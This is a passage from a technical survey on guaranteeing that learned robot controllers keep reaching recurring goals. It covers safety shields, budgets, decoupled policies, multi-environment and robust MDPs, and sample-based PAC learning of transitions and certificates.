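The safety shield was meant to keep the lander from leaving the area or landing outside the pad. STARs also increased the pressure to approach the pad, which made successful landings more frequent and faster. But the lander does not move one cell at a time, so no theorem applies, and it failed to land on the pad in 26 of the 200 trials. The 87 percent success rate also depends on a well-chosen γ, and the lander only had to reach its goal once. The result suggests that a crude map can help guide a learned policy, but it does not support a guarantee that the policy will keep returning.

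### Changing the goal or losing a move

Templates let the software change a shield while the agent is running. If a new recurring goal arrives, the software computes a template for that goal and combines it with the existing one. For the patrol robot that has to visit a north and a south gate, the combined template has live groups leading to each gate. Every time the robot turns north at the crossroads, the shield pushes it more strongly to turn south. The counters replace the pointer that a designer would otherwise add to the arena.

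Combining templates preserves the guarantee only if, when the new goal arrives, the robot is at a position from which it can still achieve all the goals together. Anand and colleagues argue that this requirement is often harmless for mobile robots, which can usually retrace their steps from any safe position. Templates can also conflict, for example if one goal requires a move that another forbids, and the software then has to compute further.

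The shield can also handle some faults. If an action is temporarily unavailable, the shield leaves it out until it is available again. If an action fails permanently, the software marks it as unsafe and adjusts the rest of the template. But if the way from B to D is permanently blocked, a robot at B can only wait or drive to E, so it is no longer guaranteed to return to D. A robot still at D has no guarantee either, because the forklift can stop it from returning whether it goes to A or C. No shield can restore the guarantee unless there is another route.

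### Putting a price on interference

In *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (2019), Guy Avni, Roderick Bloem and colleagues treat interference as a cost to minimise. In a quantitative game, moves have costs, and the players compete over the total or average cost, not only over winning. As Anand and colleagues describe this approach, a cost function measures how much a deterministic shield changes a policy's choices, and the shield combines the policy with an additional liveness objective. The balance between the two is fixed before operation. The shield does not use the policy's probabilities and cannot adapt to a changed goal or arena.

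Such a formulation lets the designer set the penalty for interference in each situation. Overruling a driver in a narrow aisle may be much worse than doing so in an empty hall, whereas a budget counts both the same way. But suppose the warehouse policy always waits at B, and the only penalty is one unit each time the shield overrules it. With a budget of k waits, the shield overrules the policy once every 3 + k steps, so the average penalty is 1/(3 + k) per step. A larger budget always lowers this average, and no finite-memory shield has the lowest average among those that keep the robot returning. The designer therefore also has to penalize lateness or set a deadline.

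### When the policy already returns

Some controllers meet their recurring goals but occasionally break a safety rule. A shield that corrects these safety errors can destroy the controller's liveness. For example, an arbiter may have to grant each of two resources infinitely often, but never both in response to the same request. A faulty arbiter that grants both at every request meets the recurring goal but breaks the safety rule. If the shield always corrects this by granting only the second resource, the first is never granted.

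A liveness-preserving shield, published in 2017, avoids this. It extends the shields that hand back control after an error by adding a condition to the game that the corrected outputs must meet the recurring goals if the controller's own outputs do. The shield must also keep ending its recovery periods. In the example, it could alternate between the two resources when it corrects the arbiter.

Such a shield would not help the warehouse robot that waits forever. The robot's own policy does not meet the goal, so the condition does not require the shield to meet it either. The designers chose this weaker guarantee because they wanted a shield to deviate from the controller only when necessary. For a recurring goal, it is never necessary to intervene now rather than one step later, so a shield that followed this rule strictly would never intervene. Budgets and STARs solve this by giving up strict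 necessity and intervening at a somewhat arbitrary time.

### One policy for each goal

If an agent has several recurring goals, a designer can train a separate policy for each and switch between them at random. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. The agent moves through a graph with no adversary. At each step, a scheduler that knows neither the graph nor the goals picks which policy chooses the next move.

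Switching between policies in a fixed order can keep an agent from reaching its goals. In an example from Avni and colleagues, a coffee robot has to reach one position at the left end of an office and another at the right end, with a separate policy for each. If the policies alternate, the robot steps left, then right, and never reaches either end. They prove that every deterministic scheduler fails in this way on some graph. If the scheduler tosses a coin at each step to choose the policy, the robot reaches both ends infinitely often with probability 1.

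Even a random scheduler can fail if the policies are unsuitable. Avni and colleagues construct policies that visit their goals at exponentially growing intervals. Each policy meets its own goal when it runs alone, but when the scheduler switches between them at random, the agent may stop reaching the goals because it is rarely in the right position at the right moment.

They rule this out by requiring a fixed number L such that, after any history, each policy running alone would reach its goal within L steps on average. Every finite-memory policy that meets its goal satisfies this condition. If the graph is strongly connected and the scheduler always picks each policy with probability at least some fixed ε > 0, the combination reaches all the goals infinitely often with probability 1.

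This is enough to make visits to the goal recur forever with probability 1. A policy whose average time to the goal is at most L has at least an even chance of getting there within 2L steps. The scheduler picks this policy for 2L steps in a row with probability at least ε to the power 2L. So however the play has gone, the next 2L steps include a visit with at least some fixed positive probability, and there are infinitely many such periods.

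The calculation also shows why the visits may be rare. Suppose the patrol robot's two gates are 20 steps apart, and the scheduler tosses a fair coin at each step. If the robot stays at a gate whenever the scheduler picks that gate's policy, it needs 420 steps on average to get from one gate to the other, while a robot with a pointer needs 20. A scheduler that usually keeps the same policy for several steps would shorten the trip and still satisfy the theorem. Avni and colleagues expect their methods to take time exponential in the size of the system in general, and they leave faster versions to later work.

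A policy trained for one goal may make a move that another goal forbids, so choosing randomly between policies does not ensure safety. Before each move, all the policies therefore share their sets of safe actions, and the selected policy must choose from the actions that all of them allow. For this to work, any beginning of a run that can still be continued to meet each goal separately must also have a continuation that meets all the goals together.

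The policies need still more coordination when each goal is to stay within some set of positions from some moment on, because they must all follow the same cycle. In the solution of Avni and colleagues, each policy guesses a route and a cycle, and guesses again when another policy's move does not fit. Each policy therefore needs information about when the scheduler has picked it. For general parity objectives, it can also need information about which of the other policies made each move.

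### Choosing a shield

For a single goal with a firm deadline, a budget is usually the right choice. It is easy to check, works with any policy, and gives an explicit limit on the gap between visits to the goal if the arena has no recurring assumptions. If a forklift can block the corridor indefinitely, the budget still limits the robot's own delays but not the gap between visits.

STARs work well when the policy's probabilities are meaningful and the operator needs to change how often the agent visits a goal, or add goals, during operation. A quantitative game is worth the extra modelling if interventions have very different costs and the goal will not change. A liveness-preserving shield fits a controller whose recurring behaviour engineers have verified or have other good reason to trust.

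Decoupled planning is attractive if different teams supply the policies or the list of goals changes often, since adding a recurring goal doesn't require changing the existing policies. It offers only an almost-sure guarantee without a deadline, so it would be a poor choice for a robot whose battery lasts 50 moves. Its theorems also don't cover an adversary such as the forklift.

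## Known transitions with unknown probabilities

An engineer often knows everything that can happen next but not how likely each outcome is. A warehouse manager knows that forklifts sometimes block the aisle at A and always move on eventually, but seldom knows how likely a blockage is to clear in the next minute. If chance governs the environment, this is the mildest kind of ignorance, and it often doesn't prevent a guarantee that the agent will keep reaching a recurring goal.

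### A corridor that clears at random

In the blocked corridor, the forklift could park at A forever, so the robot had no guarantee from any position. Suppose instead that the aisle at A clears with a fixed probability r at each step, independently of earlier steps, and the robot then moves on to B or D. At C, the robot gets back to D with probability c and otherwise ends up at T.

The robot drives from D to A and from B to D, as before. It is still stuck at A after n steps with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which tends to zero for every r above zero. Each blockage therefore ends with probability 1, so the robot returns to D infinitely often with probability 1.

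The robot needs 1/r steps on average to get past A. The table also gives the chance that a trip from D through A and B back to D misses the deadline of 50 moves.

| r | Average steps to get past A | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95% |

Unless the aisle always clears at once, no bound on the gap between visits holds, because a still longer blockage always has positive probability.

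### End components

The corridor illustrates a general fact about finite MDPs, which Raskin and Sankur (2014) recall in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. Whether an agent can meet a recurring goal with probability 1 depends only on the support, the set of transitions with probability above zero. The proof uses end components. An end component is a set of positions, with a choice of allowed moves at each agent position, that meets two conditions:

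- No allowed move and no chance outcome leads out of the set.
- From every position in the set, a path of allowed moves and chance outcomes leads to every other.

An agent can therefore stay in an end component forever and keep revisiting every state in it. In the warehouse, D, A and B form an end component with the moves from D to A and from B to D. B also forms one on its own, because the robot can wait there, and T forms another. C and E belong to none, because chance can take the robot from C to T, and it cannot return from T.

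The proof has three steps. Let n be the number of positions and p the smallest transition probability above zero.

1. Whatever the agent does, the positions that it visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If a play keeps returning to a chance position, every possible outcome there also keeps occurring, because the probability of missing an outcome k times in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵏ. Chance therefore cannot lead out of the set.
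2. In an end component with a goal position, the agent can visit the goal infinitely often with probability 1. It always takes a shortest path towards the goal, which has fewer than n moves, so it arrives within n moves with probability at least pⁿ. If chance diverts it, it is still in the end component and can try again.
3. The agent can therefore meet its goal with probability 1 exactly when it can reach such an end component with probability 1. By the same argument, it can do this exactly when it can stay in a region where a path to one of these components always remains open.

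The proof requires only that p is above zero. Two finite MDPs with the same support therefore have the same almost-sure winning region, and one strategy works for both. This strategy needs no memory or random choices, as *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) notes.

A slightly modified version of the classical algorithm for games can find the region. Step 1 now keeps every position from which some path leads to a goal, so it treats chance as a helper. Step 3 still treats chance as an adversary and removes every position from which chance could lead into the trap. In the warehouse, the trap contains only T. Step 3 also removes C, because chance can lead from there to T, and E, whose only exit leads to C. This leaves D, A and B, which all have a path to D.

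The arena must be finite for the possible transitions alone to determine whether an agent can reach its goal infinitely often with probability 1. Suppose a server's goal is to empty its queue again and again, and at each step the queue grows by one request with probability p and otherwise shrinks by one. If p is 0.4, the queue empties infinitely often with probability 1. If p is 0.6, a queue with one request has only a 2/3 chance of ever emptying, and the server empties it only finitely many times. The possible transitions are the same in both cases, but the queue has no upper limit, so the chance of emptying it within a fixed number of steps has no positive lower bound across all queue lengths.

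### Where the values matter

The probabilities matter when the agent cannot succeed with probability 1. From C, the warehouse robot gets back to D with probability c and can then keep returning forever, so c is its best chance of meeting the goal. The same holds for E. In general, the best achievable probability is the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains a goal position. If the engineer can only sample the environment, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives a method for computing upper and lower bounds on the best probability of reaching a target, with a chosen confidence.

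How often the robot visits D also depends on the probabilities. If a cleared aisle leads to B and D equally often, the robot needs 1.5 + 1/r moves on average between visits to D. That is 3.5 moves if r is 0.5 and 101.5 moves if r is 0.01.

For the same reason, an engineer who doesn't know r cannot say which route is best. Suppose the warehouse also has a detour that always brings the robot from D back to D in 20 moves. Both routes meet the recurring goal with probability 1, but the aisle is quicker on average only if r is above about 0.054, and the robot has to try the aisle to find out whether it is.

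### Learning the reward without missing the goal

In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) show how an agent can learn transition probabilities and rewards during operation without giving up its omega-regular objective. The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound p_min on their probabilities. It learns the reward for each move, a number between 0 and 1, when it makes the move, and it tries to maximise its long-run average reward.

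For an almost-sure guarantee inside one end component with a goal position, their agent proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses randomly among the component's moves for a number of steps fixed in advance, and estimates the probabilities and rewards from what happens.
2. It computes the strategy that earns the highest average reward in the estimated model.
3. It follows this strategy for a long fixed period, then moves randomly for n steps, and repeats this forever.

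Exploration cannot prevent the agent from returning to its goal, because every move it tries keeps it inside the component. Each burst of random moves has at least some fixed positive probability of visiting the goal, so the agent visits it infinitely often with probability 1. This holds even if misleading samples cause the agent to earn less reward than it could. If the engineer sets p_min too high, only the guarantee about the reward may fail, but if a transition is missing from the map, the guarantees about the goal and the reward can both fail.

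How good the result is depends on how much memory the agent has. For a recurring goal and a single end component, Křetínský and colleagues prove that three combinations are achievable. The designer chooses ε and γ in advance, and each can be any positive number.

| Recurring goal | Memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| almost sure | finite | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
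| almost sure | unlimited | the best, with probability 1 |
| sure | unlimited | the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |

An agent with finite memory can use only a limited number of observations, so there is always some chance that it draws the wrong conclusion from them. With unlimited memory, it can keep learning in ever longer periods.

The sure version requires that the agent could reach its goal even if an adversary chose the random outcomes. The agent pursues its reward and monitors its visits to the goal. If it goes too long without a visit, it switches permanently to a strategy that is sure to win. With a fixed time limit, an unlucky stretch would eventually trigger the switch, so the agent raises the limit over time to keep the total probability of ever switching below γ.

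For a single recurring goal, a designer who accepts a reward slightly below the best can use a budget shield to avoid both the permanent switch and the unlimited memory. With a large budget, the trips to the goal hardly affect the average reward. Křetínský and colleagues need the more elaborate method because they cover all parity objectives, for which the agent may be unable to force a visit to a particular position.

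Their results show that learning is compatible with a guarantee, but they do not provide a practical training schedule. One lemma requires probability estimates accurate to ε·p_min/(24n). With three positions, p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.000014. Estimating a single probability that precisely with 95 percent confidence takes about ten billion trials by the standard bound. A robot that only has to choose between the aisle and the detour would need far fewer trials, unless r were very close to 0.054. The paper contains no experiments that show how much exploration is enough in practice.

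If the arena has several end components, the guarantee covers only the one in which the agent settles. A robot that goes through a one-way door from one hall to another may earn nearly the best reward available in the second hall, even though the first offered more. Křetínský and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose between components it has not yet explored.

### One of several known environments

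Sometimes an engineer can list a few candidate environments but doesn't know which one is real. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a medical treatment that must work for two patient populations when doctors cannot tell which one a patient belongs to. They introduced the multiple-environment MDP for such cases. It is a finite set of MDPs with the same positions and actions but different transition probabilities, and the agent needs one strategy that works in all of them.

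If every candidate MDP allows the same transitions and only their probabilities differ, the almost-sure question is no harder than for a single MDP. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, prove that a designer can discard all but one of the candidates with the same support, meaning the same set of possible transitions.

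For example, a robot may be in one of two buildings. In the first, the east door opens with probability ½ on each attempt and leads to a charger, while the west passage is a dead end. In the second, the east door never opens and the west passage leads to the charger. Once the robot reaches the charger, it can keep returning to it. A robot that knew which building it was in could succeed with probability 1.

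Without this knowledge, it can try the east door 20 times and then go west. This always works in the second building and fails in the first with a probability of about one in a million. More attempts reduce the risk, but no strategy brings it to zero. If the robot ever gives up on the door, it may do so in the first building after a series of unlucky attempts, and if it never gives up, it waits forever in the second. The robot can therefore win limit-surely but not almost surely. In a single finite MDP, winning limit-surely implies winning almost surely. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a recurring goal in an abstract arena.

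They also use two card games to show how the kind of evidence matters. In the first, a player has to name the card missing from a deck and may draw as often as they like, returning each card and reshuffling. The player wins with probability 1 because they know the answer once they have seen all 51 remaining cards, which takes about 230 draws on average. In the second, the player has to name a card that appears twice in the deck. More draws make their guess more reliable but never certain, so they can win only limit-surely.

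When the agent observes a transition that is impossible in some candidate environments, it can rule them out permanently. An almost-sure strategy can use this to try the remaining candidates in turn. The agent acts for n moves as if the first candidate were real. If it has then reached an end component where acting this way would succeed in that candidate, it continues, and otherwise it tries the next one. If it settles in such a component but another candidate is real, it either visits the goal there anyway or eventually sees a transition that rules out the candidate it was following.

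The problem's difficulty depends mainly on the number of candidates. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but all known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

| Question for a recurring goal | Fixed number of candidates | Any number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Can one strategy succeed with probability 1 in all of them? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
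| Can strategies get arbitrarily close to 1 in all of them? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| What is the best probability that one strategy can guarantee, approximately? | NP-hard even for two | at most exponential space |

Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, settled the almost-sure question for recurring goals and a wider class of objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues settled the limit-sure question. In the almost-sure algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues, each additional candidate can double the running time, so five candidates can multiply it by about 32 and twenty by about a million. Suilen and colleagues show that guaranteeing only a positive probability of success in every candidate is easier. The agent can pick a candidate at random and follow a strategy for it, so a computer can check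 each candidate separately.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives the bound in the last row. Chatterjee and colleagues had needed doubly exponential space. The paper starts from a different problem, in which the environment is drawn at random from a known distribution, called the prior, and the agent maximises its average probability of success. For success with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to it, this problem has the same answer as the original one if the prior gives every candidate a positive probability. For example, if the rarest candidate has probability 0.01 and the average is 0.999, the agent succeeds in that candidate with probability at least 0.9. This lower bound tends to 1 as the average does.

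For success probabilities below 1, the two problems can differ. Suppose one of two doors leads to the charger, the other leads to a dead end, and the robot gets one attempt. If the east door is right with probability 0.9, the robot takes it and succeeds with probability 0.9. If an adversary picks the building, it can make either fixed choice fail, but a coin toss succeeds with probability ½ in both buildings. This is also the robot's best average success probability under the least favourable prior, which gives each building probability ½. Bordais and Raskin prove that such an equality always holds, and their algorithm uses it to find the probability the agent can guarantee against an adversary.

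### Probabilities within given limits

An engineer who has measured how often the aisle clears may know only that r lies between 0.01 and 0.5. A robust MDP represents this uncertainty by giving each action a set of possible probability distributions. Each time the agent acts, an adversary sees the action and picks a distribution from the set, possibly a different one each time.

In the corridor, the robot still returns infinitely often with probability 1. The adversary's worst choice is 0.01 at every step, so the average wait is at most 100 steps. If the range starts at 0 instead of 0.01, the adversary can choose 0 forever, and the robot is back in the original blocked corridor. Requiring only that each choice be above zero isn't enough, because if the adversary chooses 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the aisle stays blocked forever with probability ½. The engineer therefore needs a positive lower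 limit such as p_min.

*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that decide whether the agent can succeed with probability 1. The algorithms use a subroutine to query the sets of possible transition probabilities, and they handled standard examples with up to thousands of positions. They don't need the structural assumptions that earlier work on robust MDPs often made, such as that every strategy eventually settles in a single group of positions.

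If the robot starts at C and gets back to D with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, the highest chance of success it can guarantee is 0.8. In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compute such values exactly when linear inequalities define the set of possible transition probabilities. They prove that both the agent and the adversary have optimal strategies that use no memory or random choices.

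The algorithm starts with any memoryless strategy for the agent and computes its worst-case result in polynomial time. For a recurring goal, it first finds the end components in which the adversary can keep the play away from the goal forever. It then solves a linear program that treats probability as a flow through the arena to find the largest share the adversary can direct into these components. It then improves the agent's strategy and repeats the evaluation.

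Comparing one move at a time can miss an improvement. If the robot's current strategy is to drive from D to A and wait forever at B, its chance of success is zero from every position. Driving from B to D therefore looks no better than waiting, although always driving from B to D would raise the chance to 1 at D, A and B. The algorithm avoids getting stuck because it also searches for improvements with the method for almost-sure winning.

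The alternative is to translate the robust MDP into an ordinary game with chance, in which the adversary has one move for each corner of a set. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, the new algorithm scaled much better than the translation on two families of examples in which the number of outcomes grew with the arena, but the translation was faster on a grid world with few outcomes per action.

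Robust MDPs are more pessimistic than a list of candidate environments because the adversary chooses the probabilities again at every step. Raskin and Sankur point out that the agent therefore gains nothing from what it has observed. In the two-door example, the coin toss no longer guarantees a probability of ½, because the adversary sees which door the robot has chosen and can make it the wrong one. A robust MDP therefore suits an environment whose probabilities may vary from step to step within the limits. If they are fixed but unknown, the guarantee still holds but may be much weaker than necessary.

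A shield can use the same sets when the engineer has estimated them from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn a set for each unknown distribution, with a PAC guarantee that the sets contain the true values. Their shield keeps the worst-case probability of ever violating a safety rule below a chosen limit. It tracks how much of the allowed risk remains, because small risks can add up unnoticed when each step has only its own threshold. The shield enforces only safety, not a recurring goal.

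## Learning which transitions exist

The guarantees in the previous section require a complete list of the transitions that can occur. An engineer who doesn't have this list can watch the system and record every transition that occurs. Every recorded transition is real, so the resulting list can be wrong only by leaving some out.

### One missing transition

Suppose the floor between D and A has a loose drain cover. On each drive from D to A, the robot catches a wheel in it with probability 0.0001 and ends up at T. The engineer tests the robot for 1,000 circuits. There is about a 90 percent chance that the wheel never catches during the test, in which case the map shows the drive as safe. The algorithm for almost-sure winning then reports that the robot will keep returning to the depot forever with probability 1.

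In service, 63 percent of such robots are stuck at T within 10,000 circuits, and all but about one in 22,000 are stuck within 100,000. The true probability of returning forever is zero. A small error in the probability of a known transition would have done much less harm. If the engineer had misjudged how often the aisle at A clears, the robot would still return, but earlier or later than expected.

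An omission can also hide a way to succeed. A door that opens once in 10,000 attempts may look permanently shut, so the engineer wrongly concludes that the robot has no route. The engineer then misses a valid guarantee but does not give a false one.

### What no learner can promise

A PAC guarantee needs a number of samples that the engineer can compute in advance. This number may depend on the size of the arena, the margin of error and the confidence, but it must work for every MDP of that size, because the engineer does not know which one the agent is in. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that, among objectives in temporal logic, such a number exists only for finitary ones. An objective is finitary if there is a fixed H such that the first H steps of any play determine whether it succeeds.

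This excludes recurring goals, since no finite record is enough to tell whether the agent meets them. It also excludes both reaching a goal once with no deadline and staying away from T forever. Rajeev Alur and three co-authors published a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

The proof uses two arenas that look alike until a rare event occurs. For example, a robot might be in a lift with two buttons, where each press moves the lift with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In one building, the left button takes the lift to the charger and the right one takes it to a cellar with no way out. In the other, the buttons are reversed. A robot that knows which building it is in reaches the charger with probability 1 by pressing the correct button until the lift moves.

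A learner may try both buttons as often as it likes, but until a press has an effect it can only guess, and in at least one of the buildings the guess is wrong at least half the time. After N presses, the chance that none has had an effect is (1 − p)ᴺ. To fail with probability at most δ in both buildings, the learner therefore needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. Whatever number the engineer fixes in advance, some smaller p makes it too low.

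Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other objective that is not finitary. They look for a pattern that succeeds if repeated forever but that a fixed continuation can make fail after any number of repetitions, or the reverse. For a recurring goal, one such pattern is circulating between D and A. A robot that does this forever succeeds, but after any number of circuits it can still end up at T and fail. One can therefore build two arenas in which the robot circulates until a rare event occurs, and its action determines whether that event leads to more visits or to T.

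*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) repeats an even simpler example from Alur and colleagues, in which the goal is to stay in one position forever. One action always keeps the agent in place, and the other makes it leave with probability p. An agent that always chooses the second action eventually leaves, but the two actions look identical until it has left once.

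Finitary objectives are learnable because a transition too rare to appear in testing is also unlikely to occur within H steps. If the unseen transitions have a total probability of at most one in a million per step, they affect at most 1 percent of plays over 10,000 steps. The theorem still rules out learning a recurring goal with a deadline, such as "a visit in every 50 moves", because that is a safety property with no end date. The goal becomes finitary, and therefore learnable, if it only has to hold for the first 10,000 moves.

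Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms on arenas like the lift, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed far more samples to come within 0.1 of the best success probability in 90 percent of runs. They eventually learned good policies, as the theorem allows, but an engineer who doesn't know p cannot tell when that has happened.

### A lower bound on every probability

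The obstacle disappears if the engineer knows a number p_min above zero such that every possible transition has at least this probability. The chance of missing a given transition in n tries is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this chance down to δ, a learner needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tries. For δ = 0.001, that means 688 tries if p_min is 0.01 and 6,905 if p_min is 0.001.

With p_min, a finite test can support a claim about an endless play. In the earlier ramp example, 300 clean crossings could not rule out a small risk of failure on each crossing, which would make failure certain in the long run. If p_min is 0.01, that risk is either zero or at least 1 percent, so enough clean crossings are strong evidence that it is zero.

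The warehouse robot's route depends on three steps: the drive from D to A, the random outcome at A, and the drive from B to D. If the three steps share an allowed error of 0.001 equally, the robot needs to try each step 797 times. If no try takes the robot outside D, A and B, the engineer can state with 99.9 percent confidence that the robot will keep returning to the depot forever with probability 1.

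The statement holds only if p_min is no larger than the true minimum transition probability. With the loose drain cover, that minimum is at most 0.0001, and there is a 92 percent chance that the fault never occurs in 797 drives from D to A. An engineer who assumed a p_min of 0.01 would therefore probably certify a robot that is sure to get stuck.

To map a whole arena, a learner has to divide the permitted error δ among all the transitions it might miss. An action can have at most 1/p_min outcomes, so for m combinations of a position and an action, Ashok and colleagues allow each transition an error of δ·p_min/m. With δ = 0.001 and p_min = 0.01, the nine combinations in the warehouse need 1,365 tries each. A million combinations need only 2,521 tries each, because the number of tries per combination grows with the logarithm of m, but the total is still 2.5 billion tries.

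### Estimating the chance of success

If the agent cannot reach its target with probability 1, the engineer also needs to estimate probabilities. Ashok and colleagues compute an interval for the best probability of reaching a target. They count how often each outcome follows each action and subtract a margin from the observed frequency. They then assume that all the remaining probability leads to failure for the lower end of the interval, and to success for the upper end.

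In their example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability ½ each. Suppose the first five tries reach the target once and the dead end four times. With a permitted error of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the chance of success is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed more than a billion steps before it could change its first estimate.

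The learner must also recognise when a play is trapped in an end component without the target. If it missed an exit, it would wrongly set the chance of success to zero. Before it concludes that there is no exit, it therefore tries each action that seems to stay inside the component as many times as the formula for p_min requires.

Ashok and colleagues tested their method on 16 standard problems, with 30 minutes for each, at two levels of prior knowledge. They gave the learner p_min in both settings. In one, they also gave it the number of outcomes each action has, so it could detect when it had observed them all. The table shows some of the resulting interval widths, where a width of 1 gives no information.

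| Problem | Positions | Number of outcomes known | Only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |
| cloud-5 (game) | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| mdsm-2 (game) | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |

When the number of outcomes was known, every interval was narrower than 0.1. When only p_min was known, six intervals were that narrow, and five problems yielded no useful result. Even partial knowledge of which transitions exist is therefore more useful to an engineer than a long series of samples.

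The method also works for stochastic games, which contain an adversary as well as chance. But during sampling, either the learner must be able to choose the adversary's moves or the adversary must play fairly. Otherwise, the adversary could withhold its best moves until sampling ended. For example, if a forklift driver never parks at A during sampling, the data won't show that the driver can park there. Knowing p_min does not help, because it bounds only the probabilities of chance events.

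A related method estimates long-run averages. If each visit to the depot earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is the frequency of visits. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, compute such averages from p_min and the intervals that the samples give. A simpler approach would use a known theorem on how much the average changes when the probabilities are slightly wrong, but it would require the learner to have found every transition and would need an astronomical number of samples even for chains with a handful of positions.

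### Learning a policy for a recurring goal

Perez and colleagues present ω-PAC, a learning algorithm for recurring goals and all other omega-regular objectives. The algorithm needs the ε-recurrence time T, which measures how long a play must run before its start shows how it will continue. T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a play has twice visited every position of an end component that the agent's policy never leaves.

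The algorithm keeps an estimated model of the arena and assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times leads directly to success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps from the start, and updates the model. The optimistic assumption leads the policy to explore rarely tried actions. When the policy can no longer reach any action tried fewer than k times, the algorithm stops and returns that policy. For a suitable k, the returned policy's success probability is within 6ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

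They tested it on a small grid where a robot must visit two cells infinitely often, like the patrol robot with its two gates, and avoid a trap. If the robot chooses "north-east", it moves north or east, with probability 0.4 each, and stays in place with probability 0.2. The other three actions, "north-west", "south-east" and "south-west", work the same way. The arena, including memory for the two goals, has 12 positions with four actions each. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal.

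The guarantee was much weaker than this result. It promised only a success probability within 0.3 of the best, with 90 percent confidence, and the formula for k calls for about 71 million tries of each action. The formula also uses the true value of T, which is 19 here. An engineer who knows only p_min has to use an upper bound that Perez and colleagues derive from it:

T ≤ 2n · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_minⁿ),

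where n is the number of positions. With n = 12 and p_min = 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion.

If the robot can meet its goal with probability 1, an engineer can find a strategy that does so, called an almost-sure strategy, from the set of possible transitions alone, without precise probabilities. By the rule of Ashok and colleagues, trying each action 35 times is enough to find all the transitions in this grid with 90 percent confidence. An engineer should therefore first learn which transitions exist and check for an almost-sure strategy, and estimate probabilities only if there is none.

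### Certificates learned from samples

Sometimes the policy already exists and the engineer only wants to prove that it works. In a known game, ranks that fall with every move can serve as the proof. When chance is involved, it is enough for the rank to fall on average. A function V that gives every position a non-negative number is a ranking supermartingale if, at every position s outside the target,

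V(s) ≥ (average of V at the next position) + ε

for some fixed ε > 0. In a finite MDP, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every position. It then also proves that the policy returns forever, since after each visit the play continues from a position that has the same guarantee.

For the corridor that clears at random, the average number of moves to the depot D, written V, is such a function. Suppose the corridor clears with probability 0.01 per step and then leads to B or D equally often. Then V is 0 at D, 1 at B and 100.5 at A, and it falls by exactly 1 on average with each step outside D.

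In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) conclude that without p_min, a computer can neither find nor check such certificates using a number of samples fixed in advance. In their example with three positions, the only way to the target is a transition of tiny probability. Until that transition occurs, the arena looks exactly like one in which the policy is stuck forever.

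This example is decisive for checking a certificate, because the same candidate is correct in one arena and wrong in the other. It is not decisive for finding one, because a learner could guess the ranks 2, 1 and 0, which are correct whenever the transition exists. A second pair of arenas rules out finding one by guessing. In the first arena, position a rarely leads to b, and b rarely leads to the target. In the second, a and b are swapped. A certificate must rank a above b in the first arena and below b in the second, and a learner that has seen no movement cannot know which ranking is right.

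With p_min, Akshay and colleagues prove that a learner can find a certificate. It estimates the transition probabilities and computes the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. The resulting function is also valid in the real MDP if

B·η < 1,

where B is its largest value and η is the sum of all errors in the estimated probabilities. In the corridor, B is 100.5. If the aisle still leads to B and D equally often, the estimate of 0.01 may be wrong by just under 0.005.

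This condition is stricter than necessary. If the aisle really clears with probability r, the function falls by r/0.01 on average at A, so the certificate fails only if r is zero. With r = 0.001, for example, the function still falls by 0.1 on average.

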